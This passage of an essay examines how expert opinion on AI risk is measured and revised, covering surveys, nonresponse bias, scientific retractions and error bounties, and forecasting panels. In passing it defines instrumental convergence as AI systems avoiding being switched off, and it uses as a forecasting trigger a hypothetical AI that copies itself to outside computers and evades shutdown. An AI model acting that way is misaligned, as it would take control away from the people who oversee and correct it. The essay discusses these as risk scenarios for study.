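The tenfold coverage in the illustration is an assumption, and the real figure varies widely. Coxon's resignation post drew about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's similar one seven months earlier. Someone estimating expert opinion from the news would have thought the field was far more worried in September than in February, largely because Coxon's post spread more widely.

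Headlines can also make one person's view look like a group's. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, September 2026) reported the resignation of one Anthropic researcher, Coxon, and quoted him in the headline. The plural was reasonable because several colleagues had broadly agreed with him, but readers can't tell from it how many researchers hold this view.

Reporters have good reason to favour a chief scientist's fears over a lecturer's, and a change of mind over an unchanged view, because they are more newsworthy. But readers can be misled if they treat the people quoted as a representative sample. In 2025 researchers at University College London (UCL) published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and complained that a wide range of views was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". According to Tech Brew (2025), which quotes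 them, they meant company leaders, evangelists for the technology and self-proclaimed experts. Some of these people exaggerate the danger and others the benefits, so more coverage does not necessarily make experts as a whole appear more worried.

### What anonymous surveys show

Surveys should come closer to private views, because researchers can answer without their employers or colleagues finding out. The best way to measure the effect of silence would be to compare experts' public statements with the same people's anonymous answers. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI risk, so the real proportions of silent experts are unknown and those in the illustration are invented.

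Comparing public statements with existing surveys doesn't isolate the effect of silence and publicity, because the two involve different people. Lab employees signed the July letter, whereas two-thirds of the respondents in Field's 2025 survey were academics. These groups also seem to hold different views. Field's interviews with 25 leading researchers, reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI abilities than researchers at the leading companies. If there is more alarm in a letter than in a survey, the reason may be where the participants work.

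The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, the organisers wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 15% replied. They offered payment, sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about risk wouldn't affect whether they replied.

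In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. In the UCL survey, which was larger but had a response rate of only 4%, just 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The same person could easily give both answers, although the surveys have a reputation for contradicting each other. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that AI will flood the internet with falsehoods may well worry most about falsehoods without dismissing the risk of extinction.

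Small differences in wording can matter too. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked randomly chosen groups slightly different questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% when the question covered any cause involving AI, but 10% when it covered only people's inability to control AI. The second number should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause either outcome. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the medians differed because different people got each question and the median answer was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. A rise from 5% to 10% between two surveys could therefore reflect very little change in opinion.

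#### The people who do not answer

A low response rate can badly distort a survey's results, but only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In the illustration, 45% of experts are privately worried. Suppose 24% of the worried experts answer a survey, but only 8% of the others do. The overall response rate is about 15%, as in the AI Impacts survey, and 71% of the replies come from worried experts. If the two groups' response rates are swapped, only 21% of the replies come from worried experts.

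Some people decide whether to answer a survey according to their opinions on AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. On the other side, a handful of people wrote to AI Impacts to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had been invited.

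AI Impacts has a strong reply to the charge that enthusiasts produced its survey's 5% median. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only about 10% called the subject a particular interest. The median was also 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little, who were unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on the survey out of concern about the issue.

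Sceptics who refused to take part, as Dietterich did, could still have skewed the median. A tiny informal poll suggested to AI Impacts that up to 10% of non-respondents, or about 1,700 people, might have stayed away because of their opinions. They would make up less than 9% of everyone invited. If all of them would have given answers close to zero, and the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, the true median would be roughly the answer now at the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports was still 5%.

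A more self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people at an event on AI risk at Harvard University nearly the same question before the speakers began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. They weren't a sample of AI researchers, and they answered more than two years later, but many had presumably come because the subject already worried them.

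The median is also unusually robust. The share of people who hold an opinion shifts much more easily, and news reports tend to give shares. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If supporters of a slowdown were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would be a majority of respondents whenever they made up more than a quarter of the field. Whether this result shows majority support therefore depends on how the organisers chose their sample and how many people replied.

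Earlier surveys offer only a rough baseline for opinion on slowing AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, roughly a third of researchers said that progress slower than the current pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the UCL survey, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it. The two questions are not interchangeable, because a person might oppose going as fast as possible without wanting to go slower than now. Opinion has probably moved towards caution, given how many prominent researchers did so in 2026, but these three figures are not enough to estimate how far.

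### Why familiarity and worry go together

Field's 2025 survey also helps explain why it matters who replies. He asked the experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. Those who knew the least were also the least concerned. One idea was instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

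The groups also differed on whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

Field suggests that better communication of the basic concepts would help, which implies that experts would worry more if they understood the arguments. That may be true of some experts, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Those who find the first arguments unconvincing will probably stop reading before they learn about concepts such as instrumental convergence. The test also used the safety community's own vocabulary, so it partly measured whether respondents belonged to that community. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those had come through a single fellowship programme. The most concerned respondents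 knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they would worry less if they understood it better.

The link between knowing the arguments and worrying about AI looks weaker in AI Impacts' much larger sample. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave chances of disaster similar to or somewhat higher than those given by researchers who had thought about them less. If knowing the arguments reliably made calm researchers frightened, the gap should have been wider.

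Outsiders probably hear more from experts who know the safety literature. These experts have more to tell reporters about catastrophe and are more likely to write about it unprompted. A researcher who has barely considered the question has no view to publish. Outsiders may therefore hear mostly from people with firm opinions, while much of the field has hardly formed one.

### New members or changed minds

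Even a survey that everyone answers honestly can mislead people about whether experts have changed their minds. In AI Impacts' surveys, 49% of respondents in 2016 and 69% in 2022 thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had. That increase alone does not show that a fifth of researchers changed their minds.

The field grew quickly between 2016 and 2022. Suppose it went from 100 researchers to 250, none of the original 100 left, and the same 49 of them wanted more priority for safety in both years. If 82% of the 150 newcomers agreed, the total would be 172 out of 250, or 69%. Support would have risen by 20 points without anyone changing their mind.

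The average might also stay the same if many veterans became more worried while the field filled up with unworried newcomers. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but this doesn't mean that individual researchers kept the same views. In 2023 the organisers also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, which further changed who was surveyed. In October 2025, AI Impacts was still describing the results of the 2024 survey as coming soon.

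The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins more because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it than because the opponents change their minds. If he was right, it matters little whether established experts publicly revise their views, since the field will change anyway.

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new ideas by looking at how 67 British scientists reacted to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Those who still rejected evolution ten years later were older on average than those who had accepted it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. Most of these scientists changed their minds within the decade, so the field did not have to wait for its older members to die. However, evolution had unusually strong evidence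 behind it, and the study covers well-known men who left a written record of their opinions. It would miss an obscure naturalist who quietly kept doubting, just as lists of AI experts who changed their minds miss those who did so quietly.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, gives Planck more support. It compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published roughly 8% more, drew on different earlier research, and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited.

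The stars seem to have rarely kept rivals out directly by rejecting their papers or grants. Outsiders apparently preferred not to challenge a famous scientist in a field full of that scientist's friends. Preference falsification would look similar, but these outsiders worked on something else and may never have had a view to hide. The study measured papers rather than beliefs, so it also can't show whether any collaborator privately changed position after the star died.

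These two studies suggest that average opinion in a field can shift because its members change their views or because its membership changes, and that comparing averages from two dates cannot distinguish between these causes. In AI, newcomers probably affect the average more than deaths do, because the field is young and has been growing fast. Students who entered after ChatGPT have no earlier position to revise, and if they are worried, surveys will show more worry on average even though no expert has faced any consequences for changing position. Only a repeat panel, which asks the same people again, could show how many of them had changed their views.

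## Changes in scientific publishing that make correction cheaper

Some experts keep quiet about changing their minds because they expect to be penalized for it, so one remedy is to reduce the penalty. Scientific publishers, charities and researchers have tried several ways to do this for scientists who admit errors in their papers.

### Telling honest mistakes from fraud

Retraction has a bad name partly because about two-thirds of retractions result from misconduct, according to *Retraction Reactions* (2025), an American Scientist article by the founders of the website Retraction Watch. Someone who knows only that a journal has retracted a paper therefore has good reason to suspect its authors. Honest authors could escape that suspicion if the retraction notice clearly labelled the cause as an honest mistake.

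Retraction Watch already sorts the retractions in its database by reason, using 111 codes, according to Oppenlaender. But readers have to look a paper up there to see its codes.

Authors who cheated would also want the label. Suppose that 200 of 300 retractions are for misconduct and 100 are for honest mistakes. If all the honest authors and a quarter of the cheats get the label, 50 of the 150 labelled papers are fraudulent. For a reader, the label then lowers the probability of misconduct from 67% to 33%, but doesn't rule it out. If half the cheats get the label, the probability falls only to 50%.

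A label also harms authors who don't get one. In the first case, all 150 unlabelled retractions are for misconduct, so a journal that withholds the label in effect accuses those authors of fraud. Journals that already blur the distinction to avoid lawsuits are unlikely to welcome this. They would face less legal risk if the label recorded facts an editor can check, such as who reported the error first and whether the authors handed over their data.

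Authors can also explain a retraction themselves before the notice appears. In early 2020 the chemist Frances Arnold, who had won a Nobel Prize just over a year earlier, announced on Twitter that she and her coauthors had retracted a paper because nobody could reproduce the work. She later blamed herself for not paying enough attention. People praised her for being forthright, though they might have responded less warmly to a less famous chemist.

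Editors could reduce the stigma of retraction by retracting more papers for honest errors, but some are reluctant to. Retraction Watch reported that a journal in the JAMA group refused an author's own request to retract a paper on oxycodone, on the grounds that there was no "falsification". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high". Oppenlaender found that 98% of the ACM's 354 retractions relate to a single incident. If editors retract papers only for the worst offences, readers are right to assume that a retracted paper involved one, and honest authors have more reason to fear asking for a retraction.

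### Replacing the paper

An author who retracts a paper usually loses the publication as well as admitting a mistake. The ICMJE rules allow retraction with replacement after an honest error. The author then keeps the publication in corrected form, and readers can see that the editors still trusted the author enough to print it.

A corrected replacement paper is harder to fake than a label saying the error was honest. A cheat can easily claim to have made a mistake, but to publish a replacement they would have to produce a repaired analysis that survives another round of checking. The method only works if there is something left to repair. An author whose main result has disappeared can publish a replacement that says so, but it will probably be a less impressive paper.

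The speed of replacement also matters. If a journal retracts first and then treats the new version as a fresh submission, the author may spend months with a retraction and no paper. This happened to Alyssa Smith, who found errors in one of her papers during the last year of her doctorate, while she was looking for a job.

### A prize for undoing mistakes

Smith later won one of the first Ctrl-Z Awards, named after the keyboard shortcut for "undo". The Center for Scientific Integrity, the charity that runs Retraction Watch, launched the award in spring 2026 with money from two supporters. *Announcing ‘The Ctrl-Z Award’ to honor researchers who correct the scientific record* gives the rules. The junior category is for graduate students and people within five years of finishing a PhD, and the senior category is for everyone else. Winners receive $2,500 per person or team. Scientists can't nominate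 themselves. Nominators should get the candidate's permission and must describe the error, what the candidate did about it and any difficulties the candidate met.

The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026) announced the winners in August. Smith's paper on how attention spreads through social media appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus in April 2025. Six months later she noticed a small mathematical mistake, and while correcting it she found a fatal error in the data-collection code. She designed a new analysis that supported the original findings, but too much had changed for the paper to remain as published. She is now an assistant professor, and PNAS Nexus is reviewing the new version.

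In 2019, the senior winner, Kate Laskowski, had recently joined the faculty of the University of California, Davis, when someone alerted her to duplicate values in spider data from a collaborator, Jonathan Pruitt. She investigated and announced the first retraction on Twitter, and journals eventually retracted all three papers she had based on his data. Other scientists then checked Pruitt's other work, and journals have retracted 19 of his papers. Laskowski had thought the retractions might end her career, but colleagues supported her. The judges also commended Pamela Ronald, a plant scientist who told an international conference about errors in two influential papers before the journals had finished retracting them. Her team had mislabelled a strain of bacteria.

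Laskowski was correcting the effects of somebody else's fabrication, so her case is weaker evidence of how colleagues treat people who admit their own mistakes. All three women also still have academic jobs, and a scientist who reported an error and then couldn't find work would be less likely to have a colleague to write a nomination.

A $2,500 prize is very little compensation for a retraction. If someone who retracts has a 5% chance of losing a job that pays $80,000, their expected loss in the first year alone is $4,000, which is more than the prize even if they are certain to win it. A 1% chance of winning is worth $25.

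The publicity may matter more than the money. Smith said her first instinct was to let as few people as possible find out, and that she had often wished she could talk to someone who had retracted their own paper. She hopes to be that person for others. An award also gives hiring committees a reason to count a retraction in a candidate's favour.

### Paying people to look for errors

Finding errors takes skill and time, and scientists seldom get paid for doing it. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that helped justify spending cuts in Europe. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation had omitted five of the 20 countries. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes a project meant to make such discoveries depend less on luck.

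The psychologist Malte Elson and two colleagues launched a project called ERROR at the University of Bern in February 2024. It is modeled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay hackers for reporting security flaws. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking an influential psychology paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The team had 250,000 francs and planned to check 100 papers in four years.

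ERROR chooses papers for their importance, so being chosen doesn't imply that anyone suspects the authors. The authors also promise beforehand to act on its recommendations, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* project page. Making that promise before anyone has found an error is easier than admitting to one afterwards.

The first paper, by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, turned out to have only minor errors. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his data contained at least one more undiscovered error. A January 2025 review of a 2018 study of racial bias and police killings found a major error that affected a core conclusion, and it recommended that the authors seek a correction (ERROR, 2025).

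By August 2024, authors had agreed to take part for only 17 of the 134 papers that ERROR had selected. Authors who suspected a problem in their work had good reason to ignore the invitation, since they would earn at most 500 francs and could lose a paper. ERROR may therefore mostly check papers whose authors are already confident in them.

Reviewers were also hard to find. They need to know a lot about the methods, sometimes more than the authors do, and can't have a conflict of interest. Many qualified reviewers are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who could harm their careers by finding fault with a professor's work. A fee of 1,000 francs doesn't remove that risk. One of the founders, Ian Hussey, began teaching a master's course on error detection to train more reviewers.

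AI could relieve the shortage, since it has no career to protect. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI systems catch in studies of public policy. The best systems caught about 30% in early 2025 and 99% by July 2026, at least in papers with a single error. Over the past year, the lowest price of catching half the errors fell about 90-fold. Authors would still have to deal with any false alarms.

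Cheap checking could also change scientists' incentives to admit errors. At present, a scientist who finds an error in their own work may lose fewer citations by staying silent, because the error will probably never be exposed. If anyone could check any paper for a few dollars, many more errors would come to light, and authors would have a selfish reason to report their own errors before someone else did.

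### Papers that can change

Samsonau (2026), in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, argues that errors are so damaging because a published paper is supposed to be finished. Authors who find a mistake can publish a short correction, which later readers may miss, or retract the whole paper. Programmers, by contrast, expect mistakes. When they find one, they fix it, record what they changed and why, and keep the old version in the project's history.

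Samsonau proposes that scientists keep a public record of their reasoning, failed attempts and corrections. An entry might read "fixed off-by-one error in Table 3 sample sizes". Anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy the project up to that point and continue differently, which programmers call forking. Scientists could still develop ideas privately and publish the record when they announced their conclusions.

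Versioned articles are a smaller step in this direction. Preprint servers, which host papers that haven't been through peer review, let authors post a new version while keeping the old one available. A few journals, such as F1000Research, allow this for peer-reviewed articles.

Errors in preprints can come to light quickly. In a study of retracted COVID-19 papers described by Science Chronicle (2025), the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. Peer review may explain some of this difference, because reviewers had presumably already caught the easiest errors in the journal articles.

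Samsonau concedes that serious flaws have survived for years in widely used open software, and that nobody can fork a laboratory experiment as they would a program. Samsonau replies that even a partial record reveals more than a polished paper, which is reasonable, but has no data on whether scientists who work openly suffer less when they turn out to be wrong. Papers also differ from software in that a program's users usually get the repaired version with their next update, while someone who cited the first version of a paper may never look at the second.

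### Three manuscripts withdrawn in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), OpenAI explained the flaw in each withdrawn paper. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and clarifying assumptions.

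OpenAI could withdraw the papers easily for several reasons. It had put the manuscripts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and track versions of their code, so it didn't need an editor's permission. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company had set up procedures for revisions in advance. A sign error is either there or not, so nobody had to argue about motives or judgement. No doctoral student had spent three years on the withdrawn papers, and OpenAI still had 719 others, whereas a young mathematician who withdraws one paper may lose a third of their work.

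Easier correction could encourage careless publication. Suppose that 40 hours of checking would cut the chance of a serious error from 10% to 5%. If an error would hurt the author as much as losing 1,000 hours of work, checking saves 50 hours on average, so it is worth doing. If a painless correction system reduces that loss to 100 hours, checking saves only five, and a selfish author will skip it. Any resulting error will then harm readers who relied on the faulty version.

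Some mathematicians thought OpenAI had already left too much of the work to others. A campaign group of professional mathematicians said that nobody had asked for the manuscripts, called the mass release a show of power, and urged colleagues to stop working with the company. The Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted its statement. Two months earlier, some experts had accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes the company as promising "small updates" to the paper. An author who can revise a paper at any time can treat a serious complaint as a routine update.

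The withdrawals alone don't show that OpenAI was careless. It withdrew 0.4% of its manuscripts in a day, while journals retract about 0.2% of papers. But Retraction Watch's founders think the journals' figure should be at least ten times higher. A low rate can mean that authors are careful or that nobody is checking. A public version history would help readers tell which, by showing who keeps making avoidable mistakes. Authors might then hesitate to log small corrections, for fear of looking careless.

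### Posts and reports on AI risk

Much of the writing on AI risk appears in preprints, blog posts and reports, which no journal can retract. Their authors can already correct them in minutes, but they can also change the text without telling anyone, and a reader who returns to a post may not realise that its 20% estimate used to be 5%. Versioning suits this kind of writing because the author keeps the old text available, dates each change and gives the reason. The new version can keep the same web address, so existing links lead to it, although newspaper articles will still quote the old number.

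Labels could be useful for forecasts too, but they would have to make different distinctions, since hardly anyone suspects a forecaster of inventing data. Readers want to know whether a probability changed because of new evidence, a mistake in the calculation or a second look at the same arguments. A careless forecaster would like to call a mistake an update, much as a cheating scientist would like to call fraud a mistake. Readers can often test the label by checking whether the evidence was already public when the first forecast came out.

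Authors can offer bug bounties themselves, without a journal. Ruben Arslan, who co-founded ERROR, keeps a public list of his own mistakes and decided to pay people who find more (Arslan, *Bug Bounty Program*). He had previously put up an anonymous form for reporting errors and received one submission. Organisations that publish AI forecasts could pay outsiders to check their code and spreadsheets, or have AI do it. These checks would catch a sign error in a model of AI progress, but not a bad guess about whether a superhuman AI would want power, because no reviewer knows the right answer.

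A prize for revising a view on AI risk would be harder to run fairly than the Ctrl-Z Award. Smith's judges could confirm that her code was wrong, but a jury on AI risk would have to decide which changes of mind were admirable, and would probably favour those that brought people closer to its own opinion. If a safety charity or an AI company funded the prize, sceptics could reasonably say that it was paying people to adopt its views. The jury could reduce these problems by judging only how clearly candidates explained what had changed their minds, and by honouring people who had moved in each direction.

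## Ways of recording opinion on AI risk that make revision routine

Prizes and bug bounties reward people who come forward with a correction. Another approach is to ask many experts the same questions repeatedly, so that anyone who has changed their mind only has to give a different answer.

### Anonymous rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to gather expert judgement without letting the most senior or confident people sway the rest. Experts answer questions privately and explain their reasoning. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and ask again. Someone who finds a colleague's argument convincing can change their answer without announcing it.

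*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

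If governments and companies took no extra precautions, the average expert gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Experts disagreed sharply about how likely such outcomes were, and Saeri and colleagues say the method "exposes rather than resolves" this disagreement.

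Delphi removes most of the reputational risk of revising a view, because outsiders can't tell which expert gave which answer. Experts can still get credit for taking part. The paper lists many of its participants as coauthors without linking them to their estimates.

It is less clear how often experts use this freedom, or why. Final averages don't show who moved between rounds, although Saeri and colleagues have published their data. Suppose an expert gives catastrophe a 40% chance, sees that most colleagues are below 15%, and drops to 25%. A good argument may have changed the expert's mind, or the expert may just dislike being an outlier. Organisers could test which by showing half the experts only the arguments, not their colleagues' estimates. The survey form also came with each expert's previous answers filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

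### A panel that answers every month

Three months is too short to see how experts respond to events. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is meant to run for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

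Members receive a survey every month, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. The Institute pays them for their time, and pays more if their forecasts prove accurate. Its reports give results for groups, so a member who changes an answer attracts no attention. Members also don't need to find an occasion to announce a new view, because everyone answers again when a question is repeated.

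Even with this privacy, only 57 of the 1,640 people on the Institute's industry list had completed a survey by the time of the first report, compared with 96 of the 881 on its policy list. People at AI companies may be busier, or more worried about what their employers would think. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the results to match the characteristics of the people they had set out to survey, and their main conclusions did not change. But this adjustment can't fully correct for people who didn't take part because of their opinions.

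The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time in April and May 2026. Nine months earlier, it had asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The average forecasts were:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
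|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 (15%) moved up by more than one level and now expected considerably more from AI, while about 29 (11%) moved down by more than one and expected considerably less. These changes partly cancelled out, so most of them don't show up in the averages. Few of these people are likely to have announced the change publicly.

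Some of the movement is probably noise, since people may answer the same hard question differently from one day to the next. More than a fifth of the 339 experts are also missing from the comparison, and they may have changed their views more or less than those who stayed. The question was also about AI's importance, not its danger, so someone who moves from level 8 to level 9 may expect AI's effects to be very good.

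Even a frequent survey can go out of date quickly. In the same survey, members forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

The panel's next survey covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the survey after that, which covered benefits such as longer lives. Experts who have grown more hopeful therefore have a place to record the change, which open letters rarely provide.

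### When months of argument changed little

The Institute has also tried to get experts to change each other's minds. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could earn rewards for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

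After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much. The median AI specialist gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

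In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes the 22 participants as domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about how much danger AI poses over the next century. The worried participants were all domain experts, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80.

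The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each estimate changed by a fifth, but the worried group's was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of this. Fear of the public's reaction probably doesn't either, since the Institute released the data without names. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. A good part of the dispute was therefore about how soon such outcomes might happen. The peer-reviewed version, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the project as a study of the limits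 of adversarial collaboration.

Scholars in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The answers are self-reported, and even a tiny shift could count as a yes, so the 34% may not reflect much more change than the Institute found.

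The tournament and the collaboration are both more than three years old, and the division they found between specialists and superforecasters has since become less clear. On LEAP's question about AI's importance, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17 in nine months. Superforecasters also now consider a serious AI accident or attack more likely than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 70% for superforecasters and 62% for experts that one will happen by 2050.

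The Institute did not organise any debates to bring this about. Events may have persuaded superforecasters after arguments had failed to, though many of the people are different and the questions are not the earlier ones about extinction. Asking the original 22 participants again would be a better test.

### Saying in advance what would change your mind

The participants in the adversarial collaboration also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. Along with its data, the Forecasting Research Institute published a worked example of an event that would not. A fictional participant called Eve gives AI doom a 3% chance. Eve also thinks there is a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. But Eve's estimate of doom would still be 3% after such a breach, so waiting for one would not help Eve and a worried opponent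 to agree.

One of the more promising questions for reducing the disagreement was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants expected even one of the top questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups.

An expert can publish the same kind of statement alone. For example:

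- **Current estimate:** a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.
- **Event:** an independent evaluator reports that a publicly released AI model copied itself to outside computers without human help and ran there for a week.
- **Deadline:** 31 December 2028.
- **If the event happens by then:** 13%.
- **If it does not:** 3%.

These numbers are consistent if the expert thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. The last line is easy to leave out, but an expert who would move to 13% after the event and otherwise stay at 5% expects their future estimate to average 6.6%, so they should already hold that estimate. Anyone who says a warning sign would make them more worried must therefore become a little less worried if the deadline passes without one.

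A statement like this should make it easier to revise a view in either direction. The expert who moves to 13% is keeping a promise, so critics can't easily attribute the change to money or fashion. Following a rule set in advance is also a form of consistency, which some audiences value. If an expert says nothing after the deadline, people will easily notice. These benefits are plausible, but the Institute's project measured only how much people expected to change their views, not whether they kept their word or how others judged them when they did.

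A promise to revise after a specified event can also fail because of how the event is worded. In May and June 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. An expert who had promised to change position after such a restriction could have kept the old position on a technicality. Important evidence may also come from an event that nobody thought to list.

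LEAP may provide a test of whether experts revise their estimates as they said they would. In 2026, its members gave separate estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe for slow and rapid progress to 2030. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If progress turns out to be rapid, the Institute could ask the same people again and compare their new estimates with the old ones.

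Governments could set triggers of this kind too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks unaided, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. An official who had agreed to such a trigger could change policy without having to admit that the old policy was foolish.

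### Change logs and scores

A change log is a version history for a forecast, and the AI Futures Project's regular updates work much like one. Readers who see a forecaster make small changes every few months have less reason to treat the next change as an admission of error. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and forecasters who choose to keep a change log are probably those who mind revising least.

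A log can also record mistakes in how an organisation reported a forecast. LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. That is a different claim, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its announcement, and a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for doing so.

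Scoring gives forecasters a reason to keep their published numbers honest. One common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares it. Lower scores are better. Suppose a holdout's public forecast is 20% but the holdout now privately believes 70%. Leaving the forecast at 20% gives an expected score of

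0.7 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.46.

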